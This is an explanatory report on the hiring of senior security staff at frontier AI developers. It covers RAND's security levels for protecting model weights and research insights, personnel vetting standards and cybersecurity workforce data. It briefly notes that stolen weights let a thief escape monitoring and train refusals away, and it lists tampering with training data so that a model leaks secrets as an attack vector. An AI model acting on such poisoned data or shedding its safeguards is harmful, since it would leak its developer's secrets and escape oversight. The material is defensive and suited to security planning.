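# Why frontier AI developers struggle to hire senior security talent

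## What are AI developers protecting, and whom do they need to protect it?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Unlike most technology companies, they hold something that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal. Few people have ever defended a company against an opponent of that kind, so these developers are often said to struggle to hire senior security staff. Senior here means able to design or lead a defence without supervision, usually after eight or more years of practice. Whether this is true depends on what the companies have to defend, against whom, and what counts as a shortage.

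### Weights, methods, people and buildings

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, so the file contains the results of everything the company spent on computing time, data and better methods. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs chips to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), but at 2024 prices running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

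Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that stealing a model saves the thief "at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably a lot more if talent and infrastructure are included. Newer models have long since overtaken the two he had in mind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 study, puts the growth of computing power used to train frontier models at roughly fivefold a year, so a thief today presumably saves far more.

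Besides losing money, a developer whose model is stolen loses control over how it is used. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch for dangerous requests and train the model to refuse them. Someone with a private copy escapes the monitoring and can train the refusals away. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the release of a better model within months doesn't help much, because the stolen copy is as dangerous as before. Newer models may do more to reduce the economic value of a theft. Nevo conceded some of this to Rodriguez and Harris for a country trying to keep up economically, though he thought theft might still save the country years. The loss is also irreversible. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, of a leading model leaking permanently, and pointed to press reports about Meta and the French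 developer Mistral.

Model weights are stored in known places, but the techniques that make training cheaper or models better are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. An employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, spies who apply for jobs, and researchers who talk too much at conferences. Staff are therefore targets, as are offices, where a visitor can read a screen or leave a listening device. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen technique, but one who has them can apply it to successive models.

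### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much protection an AI developer needs depends on who might try to steal its model weights. A 2024 RAND study gave the field a common vocabulary for describing this. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists from national security agencies. It sorted attacking operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. It then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and asked the experts how feasible each was for each class. Finally, it assigned defensive measures to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to counter one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

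| Level | What it should stop | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | It should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random. | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | It should stop most professional hackers who try their luck without much effort on any one target. | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | It should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access |
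| SL4 | It should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies. | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | It should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states rank highest. | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

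From the bottom of the scale to the top, the attacker's budget grows a millionfold. State attackers enter in earnest at SL4, and RAND estimated that the top states can each mount operations of that class more than 100 times a year. The definitions hedge more as they climb: a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas for SL5 one could "plausibly" claim as much. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. (Where the developers stand on the scale is a matter for later.)

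The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories, and their variety matters more for hiring than their number. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Side-channel attacks, by contrast, read secrets from a machine's physical traces, such as its electricity use, and supply chain attacks go through something the target buys. In the SolarWinds operation, which Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris, a group that analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in routine software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, with a human operator running each intrusion by hand, and had about 14 months inside before anyone noticed.

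RAND found eight attack vectors that are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A security team can therefore be very good at stopping criminals but have no practice against these vectors. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one route. The study is limited as a guide by its experts' deep disagreement about the highest levels, though they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the levels as a rough tool for calibration, not as a compliance standard.

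### The jobs in a security team

AI developers need different kinds of security staff because the routes of attack are so different. The developers' job adverts are the best public description of these staff, though adverts describe an ideal candidate, and Anthropic tells applicants that they need not meet every qualification.

Infrastructure security engineers protect the machines on which models train and run. According to OpenAI's *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, the team covers firmware (the software built into hardware), data centres, networks and the pathways for accessing the weights. OpenAI does not specify a number of years of experience for this post. The engineer is "principal" because of the scope of the job, which includes setting technical direction, owning the results in a critical area over several quarters, and leading programmes across the company.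 Hardware security is closely related, and OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security* describes a post securing the AI hardware that the company now designs itself. The work is hard partly because it relies on technology that may be insecure. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the firmware of AI chips usually goes unaudited, and that some widely used machine learning software comes with a warning against using it where security matters.

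Detection and response staff look for and remove intruders who have already got in. For an incident response engineer, Anthropic suggests five or more years of detection or response work, or three or more of software engineering. For the more senior role of *Global Detection and Response Lead*, OpenAI asks for ten or more years of experience, including experience building such teams across several countries, and the ability to command an incident while many departments want answers at once.

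Threat intelligence staff try to learn who is attacking, and how, before the attack arrives. Anthropic's *Senior/Staff Security Engineer, Threat Intelligence* places this work within detection and response. For the top post, *Principal Threat Intelligence Lead*, Anthropic wants fifteen or more years of experience, a record of briefing boards or senior officials, and close contacts at other companies that states have targeted: "when peers get hacked, you know about it". An engineer cannot gain such contacts by studying, because they come from years of being trusted with information that other people would rather keep quiet.

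Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that shows why insider risk needs its own staff. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each of them won't leak. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. Finding the leaker is more like detective work than programming. For its *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* role, Anthropic looks for eight or more years in the field, at least five of them spent conducting investigative interviews, and the ability to handle sensitive cases with minimal oversight.

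Physical security covers data centres, offices and people. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* posting calls for at least fifteen years' experience designing systems such as access control and surveillance. The engineer will also install and repair them in the field. At Anthropic, a separate team handles security for offices, travel and events, as well as crisis management and executive protection.

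The security chief, usually called the chief information security officer, oversees all of this work. The chief decides which risks the company will accept, divides the budget among the teams, and answers to the chief executive and the board. Technical depth helps, but much of the job is persuading researchers to tolerate inconvenience. RAND expected that inconvenience to grow sharply at SL4, where protecting the weights reduces productivity.

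### Neighbouring jobs that do not count

Several other kinds of work are called "security" or use the same skills but don't protect the company. One is keeping customers from misusing a model, which is the job of Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards*. This investigator looks for people who abuse Anthropic's products, while the insider risk investigator looks for people who steal from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, by contrast, works on a single team that pursues both people who try to break into the company's systems and people who misuse its models. Anthropic also recruits security experts to train models in cybersecurity, so a developer's own teams may compete to hire the same person.

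Security headcount, strictly defined, is the number of employees whose main job is protecting the company's own systems, people and secrets. It excludes people who build security products for sale, whether they work at a start-up or an AI developer.

*AI security*, a 2026 guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a field that is short of people throughout, most acutely in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking that others keep to agreements about AI), and has far more junior than senior talent. But its definition of "AI security" includes control of misbehaving AI systems, arms-control work, policy advice and founding companies, and the guide exists to encourage people to enter the field. It is decent evidence that experienced people are in demand, but weak evidence about how hard it is for a developer such as OpenAI to fill a post in detection and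 response.

### Two meanings of "shortage"

Economists use the word "shortage" narrowly. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines an occupational shortage as a lasting state in which, in a particular place, employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions. If too few qualified people exist at that wage, employers should start to outbid one another. The Economic Policy Institute's *Why is real wage growth anemic?* explains that firms offer more to poach the workers they need, rivals raise pay to keep theirs, and wages for that skill rise faster than wages elsewhere. Posts should also stay open for a long time, even at employers that pay the going rate.

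Employers tend to use "shortage" more loosely, to mean that they have fewer people than they say they need. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that employers often speak of shortages that fail the economists' test, for instance when competition from abroad keeps them from raising wages while staying profitable. A company might want ten senior engineers, offer a salary that attracts six, and be able to attract all ten by paying a third more. Its four vacancies would be a budget problem, but a survey that asks managers whether they have enough staff would record the same gap if no more engineers were available at any salary.

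One number is not enough to tell the two apart. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that vacancies alone do not prove a shortage, and its economist Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, recommended combining labour market data with background knowledge of the occupation. AI developers pay most of their technical staff very well, so high pay for a security engineer is weak evidence of a shortage unless it is rising faster than pay for comparable engineers. Vacancies are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's adverts for the threat intelligence lead and the insider risk investigator have no closing date and invite applications on a rolling basis, so an advert that has been online for a year may represent one post the company could not fill or several it filled in turn.

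Even a shortage in the strict sense should ease, though slowly, as higher pay attracts more workers. RAND's *Hackers Wanted*, a 2014 study of the cybersecurity labour market, predicted that market forces and government programmes would bring in more workers, but that steps taken then would need another five to ten years to take effect. Filling posts that require fifteen years of experience could take longer still, even with plenty of junior applicants in the meantime.

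## What staff does protection against a state attacker require?

Most of the measures RAND attached to its security levels are technical, such as encryption and isolated networks. Some concern people, and RAND gave numbers for the security team. SL1 allows a team of one. SL2 requires a qualified team, which may belong to an outside firm, to be on call at all hours. The requirements that affect senior hiring start at SL3 and change in kind at SL4, the first level that covers state attackers.

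### How the work changes from SL3 to SL5

Four of RAND's requirements for people vary by security level. One covers red teams, which attack a company with its permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of all employees, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more | No new figure |
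| Hands-on experience of capable state attackers | At least one person, from attack or defence | At least ten people, with both attack and defence represented | No new figure |
| Insider risk | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights or sensitive systems | A government-style insider programme, stricter for people with direct access to the weights; occasional integrity tests | Nobody works on the system alone; senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection and counterintelligence support |
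| Red teams and searches for flaws | An elite outside team that gets the company's designs, code and employee credentials | An outside team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services; attempts to smuggle the weights out from inside | A dedicated team that looks for unknown flaws |

At SL3, engineers and investigators do most of the work. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, read samples of the traffic to and from the weights, and follow up colleagues' reports of suspicious behaviour. Those reports are useful because colleagues can spot warning signs early. A US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out, cited by RAND, found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

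The amount of such work depends on how many people can access the weights. RAND suggested letting up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

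SL4 requires a different kind of experience, because states have abilities that no other attacker has. RAND wanted the team to include a significant number of top experts who can find important "zero-days", which are flaws that a software's maker doesn't yet know about. Someone also has to audit the code inside the company's hardware, and RAND singled out network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. The requirements for people with direct access to the weights are modeled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also wanted counterintelligence agencies to help if possible.

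The SL4 team also needs authority. RAND wrote that the team should have "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises, including a veto over product and workplace decisions that may weaken security. A security chief who has only advised other departments may find this power hard to use, even with the chief executive's backing.

SL5 calls for a still wider range of occupations. Armed guards protect the site at all times, and inspectors check every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. Some of the work is research and development, because in 2024 several of the requirements could not be met with products on the market. For example, RAND knew of no existing tamperproof device that would store the weights and run the model but could never output the weights. Building one would take chip designers and cryptographers, whose work is quite different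 from hunting for intruders. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it, with personnel security among its main tasks.

### How many people?

RAND's 5% figure sets the minimum security staff for SL3 in any company with more than 480 employees, since 5% of 480 is two dozen. The percentage still applies at SL4 because the levels are cumulative. A developer with 5,000 employees would need 250 security staff for SL3 alone, well above the 100 that RAND named for SL4, so moving from SL3 to SL4 would mainly change who is on the team.

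The hardest part of the team to hire may be small. Ten people with experience of state attackers make up a tenth of a team of 100. Five developers at SL4 would together need at least 50 such people, plus the zero-day experts, for whom RAND gave no number. These figures are all rough minimums, and RAND did not break the 100 down by job.

An illustration, which comes from none of these studies, suggests where a hundred people might go. A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If leave, illness and training cut each person's working year to 44 weeks, the figure rises to about five. Suppose a developer has three such posts: one to watch the network for intruders, one to watch how employees use the weights, and one to control entry to a data centre. Those posts take about fifteen people, not counting any engineers.

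SL2 requires only on-call duty, which is cheaper because the person on call can sleep. A company with offices in several time zones can avoid night shifts, but it still has to cover the same hours. Most of the fifteen staff need not be senior, as long as someone who can lead a response is always reachable.

### The SL5 Standard's rules for staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to write a compliance standard for SL5, although RAND did not intend its levels to be used as one. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, released the first draft in March 2026. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI developers. The version updated in June has 43 controls, or individual requirements, in ten families taken from a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards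 and Technology publishes. The standard lists OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief among its contributors, but notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

The controls fall into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. Each stream needs its own specialists. Machine security, for instance, involves negotiating with chip makers while they are still designing a chip. Supply chain security includes having people review incoming data that automated filters flag as possibly malicious.

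The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, which the task force says includes the workforce as well as facilities and hardware. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a company cannot add such capabilities quickly once it urgently needs them. They argue this more fully for chips, whose security features must be designed in before manufacture, than for people.

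The argument seems to apply to people too. A developer that started hiring on the day it chose SL5 would have six months to find candidates, persuade them to leave their jobs, vet them and train them. The standard allows provisional access during vetting, but only with extra safeguards. There may also be little slack in the schedule, since *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the current path developers will probably automate AI research before they achieve SL5.

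As the first personnel control, the company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The level depends on the position's access to critical infrastructure and to the models the company has decided need SL5 protection. The company reviews these levels every year and whenever a position's duties change. It also assigns levels to outside developers who supply the company.

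Everyone at every level completes what the standard calls a "Private SF-86". It is similar to the SF-86, the questionnaire on which applicants for a US security clearance disclose their past, but the company can use only sources that are lawfully open to a private employer. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidate and the candidate's references about character and reliability. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive post or monitoring finds a warning sign.

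Staff also sign agreements that get stricter at each level. At the first two levels, they accept confidentiality and monitoring. At SenL-3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they give notice of their travel, and at SenL-5, they accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Economists count working conditions as well as pay when they define a shortage, and many candidates will presumably need more money, or a strong sense of mission, to accept these terms.

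The physical access rules increase the number of people who need the highest level of trust. Staff can reach protected models only from hardened areas called Red Zones, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without SenL-5, including a SenL-4 employee or a visiting repair technician, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

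The earlier illustration implies that a single Red Zone running day and night would need about ten people at SenL-5 just to keep two of them inside. Researchers with the right vetting could fill these positions, but security staff would have to vet and monitor all ten people.

That task belongs to an insider threat programme, which includes people from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and the legal department. At the lower levels they run periodic criminal-record checks and audit accounts. At SenL-5 they also closely monitor what custodians do on the most restricted systems, and they can suspend someone's access if warning signs accumulate. The programme therefore needs investigators, interviewers and employment lawyers as well as engineers. The standard's personnel controls describe many of these people's duties but don't set a team size.

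Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that all this would be enough. They call private vetting inherently limited, and they leave open whether SL5 requires government involvement and how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. The US government may offer some help. According to Just Security, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on partnerships with AI companies mentions "assisting with personnel vetting".

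### Guarding what researchers know

Researchers carry training techniques in their heads, so protecting those techniques depends even more on people than protecting weights does. RAND's 2026 study of the problem lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching or talking to people, such as approaching former employees, drawing information out of someone in conversation, or reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

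Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each insight level also requires the measures for weights at the corresponding level, so the team sizes from 2024 still apply as minimums. The benchmark tables for insights add many new duties but no further headcounts.

The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing research into parts so that few people know the whole. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 introduces formal compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, so that a spy hired into one learns about only one area of research. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

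Compartments limit what a spy can take, but they don't identify the spy, and one knowledgeable employee inside a compartment can still give away the technique. The company therefore has to pay closer attention to the people it lets in. At ISL3 it screens new hires, makes spot checks and uses software that flags unusual behaviour on its systems. At ISL4 employees have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and have their publications reviewed. They also have to take holidays and rotate duties, because irregularities tend to surface when someone else takes over a job. For particular techniques, ISL5 calls for staff with government clearance or an equivalent check. It also bans remote work on protected insights, and its measures include on-site living quarters.

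Several of these rules also increase the number of staff needed. At ISL4, each compartment needs its own independent security assessment and red-team exercises. Compulsory holidays work only if a second person can do the job, and at ISL5 that person can't belong to another top compartment. A developer with several such compartments may therefore need several people with the same rare skill, whereas a more open company could share one.

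Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree with the SL5 Task Force that some of these measures could take years to prepare. They advise any organisation that might need ISL3 or above within several years to consider building up its screening, monitoring and departure procedures now. Their evidence comes from a fairly small group of 20 workshop participants, half of whom contributed remotely, and from interviews with eight experts. Only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks.

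The experts agreed about the danger from insiders and spies but disagreed about physical protection. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. A developer whose security leaders all came from software companies might therefore advertise for fewer specialists in these measures than one that had already hired former intelligence officers.

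## Does the general shortage of cybersecurity workers explain the problem?

AI developers hire security staff in a labour market that industry surveys have long described as millions of people short. The best-known figure comes from ISC2, a non-profit professional body that certifies security workers. *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) put the world's security workforce at about 5.5 million and the number needed at 10.2 million. The difference, about 4.8 million, is the workforce gap. It is not a count of funded jobs that nobody could fill, so it does not by itself explain why the developers struggle to hire.

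### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

In April and May 2024, ISC2 and the research firm Forrester surveyed 15,852 people responsible for security at their workplaces. In *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), ISC2 first estimates the size of the US workforce from survey answers about team sizes, government counts of businesses, outside estimates and its own earlier figures. It then uses the US result as the baseline for other countries, most of which lack reliable statistics.

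ISC2 calculates the gap by taking the number of security workers that organisations would like to have over the next 12 months, then subtracting the number they have now and the net number of people about to join the field. If a country's employers have ten security workers and would like fifteen, and two more people are about to enter the profession, the gap is three, even if every employer has frozen hiring.

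ISC2 stated that its workforce gap is not an estimate of job openings, and that layoffs and hiring freezes don't affect it, because an organisation needs the same staff whether or not it can pay them. In 2024 the gap grew by 19% while the workforce grew by 0.1%. In the same survey, 38% of respondents reported hiring freezes, and lack of budget replaced lack of talent as the top reason for staff shortages. Much of the gap would therefore not count as a shortage by the economists' test.

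ISC2's global gap of 4.8 million workers includes 3.1 million in China and India, but its workforce estimate leaves both countries out because it lacked reliable data. Without them, the gap is about 1.6 million, or 30% of the workforce instead of 87%.

Official figures are much smaller. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) defines its workforce gap as the net annual shortfall in people entering the profession. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* projects annual openings for a single occupation.

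| | ISC2, 2024 | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 1,298,804 | 192,900 information security analysts in 2025 |
| US need | Gap of 504,307 | 14,100 openings a year |
| UK workforce | 349,360 | 143,000 |
| UK need | Gap of 93,349 | Shortfall of 3,800 a year |

Definitions explain a lot of the difference. The US occupation leaves out security chiefs, who count as managers, while ISC2 includes people who spend only part of their time on security. Only 19% of its 2024 respondents spent their whole working week on it. Still, quoting the gap as a number of vacancies overstates demand, probably by a lot.

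### From missing people to missing skills

ISC2 has since stopped estimating the workforce gap, saying that respondents now ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025) drew on 16,029 respondents. In that survey, 59% reported critical or significant skills shortages in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who thought they had the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34%. The most common need was AI skills (41%), followed by cloud security (36%).

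Respondents also reported budget problems in 2025. In the previous 12 months, 36% had seen budget cuts, 24% layoffs and 39% hiring freezes. A third said their organisation lacked the budget to staff its team adequately, and 29% said it couldn't afford people with the skills it needed. When ISC2 asked what caused the skills shortages, 30% said they couldn't find the right people, 29% said they lacked the budget to hire enough of them, and another 10% said they could find them but not afford them.

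An AI developer with plenty of money has only the first of those three problems, and may even gain from the other two. Among organisations with 10,000 or more staff, 32% of respondents reported security layoffs and 49% reported hiring freezes. Layoffs were most common in cloud services, at 33%. An AI developer would look for infrastructure security engineers at large employers and cloud companies.

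The SANS Institute, a US security training company, found a similar shift towards skills in *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a survey of 947 security leaders and recruiters. When made to choose between two complaints, 60% chose not having the right staff and 40% chose not having enough staff. The margin had been four points a year earlier. SANS sells courses and ISC2 sells certifications, so both benefit when employers decide their staff need more training, and I would trust the direction of these results more than their size.

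Many of the missing skills are also basic. *Nine basic security tasks* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in the UK government's 2026 survey, 57% of businesses, and 24% of large businesses, lacked confidence in at least one basic task, such as removing malware or setting up a firewall. A shortage of these skills is a different problem from finding someone to audit the firmware of a company's AI chips.

### Beginners without posts, experts without applicants

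Critics of the shortage explanation point out that a single total combines two markets, one for beginners and one for experienced people. UK data suggest there are more beginners than openings for them. According to the UK government, the share of security postings open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024, and employers asked for two to six years in 63% of postings for core security roles. Employers advertised about 32,000 core roles in 2024, so roughly 5,500 were open to beginners, while about 9,100 people a year enter the market from degrees, training courses and apprenticeships. The comparison is rough, because one advert can cover several jobs and many employers don't advertise.

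The United States looks much the same. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the staffing firm CyberSN, classed 9.5% of US security postings as entry level. In 2024, 31% of respondents to ISC2's survey had no entry-level staff on their teams.

The evidence of a shortage is thinner for experienced people. In the SANS Institute survey, roles that require fifteen or more years of experience were the hardest to fill, at 27%, compared with 4% for entry-level roles, and 55% of senior hires took six months or longer. But the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024* (2024) found that security firms had the most trouble filling posts for people with three to five years' experience, which is well below senior level. Searches can also be slow for reasons other than a lack of candidates. In *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026), Deidre Diamond,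 CyberSN's chief executive, says that security posts go on hold when a company changes its top executives.

Pay has not risen as sharply as one would expect if employers across the economy were outbidding one another for security staff. The median US information security analyst earned $129,180 in May 2025, 3.4% more than the $124,910 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a year earlier, and less than the $134,040 median for software developers and testers. However, these medians cover all levels of seniority, so pay for principal engineers could be rising quickly without changing them much.

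Vacancies have fallen too. US employers posted 235,786 security jobs from January to September 2026, the lowest total for those months in the four years CyberSN has tracked. That was 26.4% below 2025, an unusually strong year, but only about 4% below 2024. Postings for security chiefs fell by 38.9% from their 2025 record, though they rose by 19.5% between the second and third quarters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects the number of security analysts to grow by 21% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. Its previous ten-year projection for analysts was 29%.

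### What AI tools are doing to demand

Three-quarters of organisations told the SANS Institute that AI was affecting the size or structure of their security teams, but only 16% had cut headcount because of it. The cuts fell mostly on entry-level work. Among organisations whose roles had changed, 32% had reduced the number of security analysts (who monitor alerts), 26% threat intelligence analysts and 22% incident responders. AI developers also recruit for threat intelligence and incident response, so they may now have more junior candidates to choose from in those fields.

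Demand for experienced people seems to be holding up better, though the data sets conflict. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) summarises a study of the G7 countries by the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group led by Cisco. Roles with senior titles grew by 65% and junior roles by 5.9%, while the share of postings asking for AI skills doubled to 28.5%. That growth is hard to reconcile with CyberSN's falling US totals. The consortium classified jobs by title, which employers can inflate, whereas CyberSN sorted postings by the work they described, and the two covered different countries. Both found demand for AI skills in some form. According to Zorz, US postings for AI security engineers more than tripled in a year to about 2,400, still only 1% of the total.

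AI tools might favour experienced staff partly because someone has to check the tools' output. In a July 2026 study by ISC2 (2026), about two-thirds of participants spent more time than before deciding when to trust or act on what an AI tool produced. A beginner who has never handled a real intrusion is presumably worse at this. ISC2 seems unsure how these jobs will change. In October it launched a coalition to map the future of AI security careers (Poireault, 2026, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*).

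### How much carries over to AI developers?

The general shortage explains little of the problem in terms of headcount. Five developers with security teams of 100, the size RAND suggested for SL4, would employ 500 people, or under 0.3% of US information security analysts. Their share of all security workers would be even smaller, because official statistics place many of those workers in other occupations. Tight budgets explain much of the shortage that other employers report, but they are not an obvious constraint on companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

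The slow market for experienced people does affect AI developers. If more than half of senior hires take other employers at least six months, an AI developer should expect some long searches too. A six-month search would use up all the time the SL5 Task Force allows for activating SL5. Higher pay might shorten the search, but it can't increase the number of people who already have fifteen years' experience.

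The surveys contain little data on the rarest specialists. Only 3% of respondents to ISC2's 2024 survey, fewer than 500 people worldwide, worked mainly in threat intelligence, and 2% worked mainly in cryptography and communications security. ISC2 did not separately count respondents who had faced a state attacker. There could therefore be a surplus of laid-off cloud engineers and a severe shortage of people who can find a foreign intelligence service in a network, and the general figures would not show the difference.

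### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

Cuts to junior hiring cannot have caused the current difficulty in hiring senior staff, because people with eight to fifteen years of experience today started between about 2011 and 2018. Concern about a shortage was growing in those years, and people who joined the profession then are becoming senior now, so the supply of ordinary senior engineers may well grow for a while before it shrinks.

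The supply of senior security workers could later shrink a lot. UK postings for core security roles fell by a third in 2024, and the share open to beginners fell from 22% to 17%, so openings for beginners roughly halved. Someone who would have started in 2026 but didn't will be missing from the pool of people with eight years' experience in 2034 and fifteen years' in 2041. James Lyne, chief executive of the SANS Institute, has warned that if too few people learn the foundations now, the profession "won't have seniors and experts later".

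Two things could make this less of a problem. Many newcomers are not recent graduates. ISC2 found that 35% of people who had joined the profession within the past year were aged 39 to 49 in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Someone who has run computer networks for fifteen years may need less time to become a senior security engineer than a 22-year-old would. AI tools might also speed up learning if employers use them to train beginners, and not only to do the tasks beginners used to learn from.

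AI developers could also train junior candidates, who are plentiful and whom the companies can afford. But a beginner hired in 2026 would not have eight years of experience until 2034, at least five years after the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be ready for SL5.

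## Where do people who have defended against states come from, and how scarce are they?

To withstand state attackers soon, an AI developer has to hire people who have already faced them, because beginners take too long to become senior. For SL4, RAND wanted at least ten such people on the team, with experience of both attack and defence. Only a few kinds of employer can provide that experience.

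### Where people learn the work

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies are the obvious source. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so its staff may have experience with both attack and defense. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies, and its officers know how to approach an employee who has debts or a grievance. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) looks for foreign spies inside the country and builds criminal cases against them. Although both have worked against foreign states, an NSA engineer and an FBI investigator could not easily do each other's jobs.

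The largest technology companies also have people with this experience, because states attack them directly. According to Black Hat's *John Flynn*, a conference speaker biography, Flynn founded the Google group that detected the Aurora attack in December 2009, which Google traced to China. Google's security staff now deal with human spies too. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a woman who approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a New York gym and claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up. He reported her to the security team and later learned that she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year.

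Companies that discover a break-in often call an incident-response firm, such as Mandiant, which Google owns. Responders go from one victim to the next, so they probably see more state intrusions in a year than most in-house teams see in ten.

Defence contractors hold secrets that foreign states have wanted for decades. IANS reports that the US agency overseeing their security identified roughly 2,900 incidents in fiscal year 2025 where foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology from contractors and universities. The agency also counted more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts that year. Much of the job is presumably deciding which reports matter.

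### Why it takes years

Few organisations face a state attacker with a close interest in them. In the SolarWinds operation, the attackers singled out only a small fraction of the organisations that had installed their back door. Security staff at the rest had to clean up the software but had no active attacker to study. Even staff at the chosen targets may have learned little at first, because the attackers stayed hidden for months.

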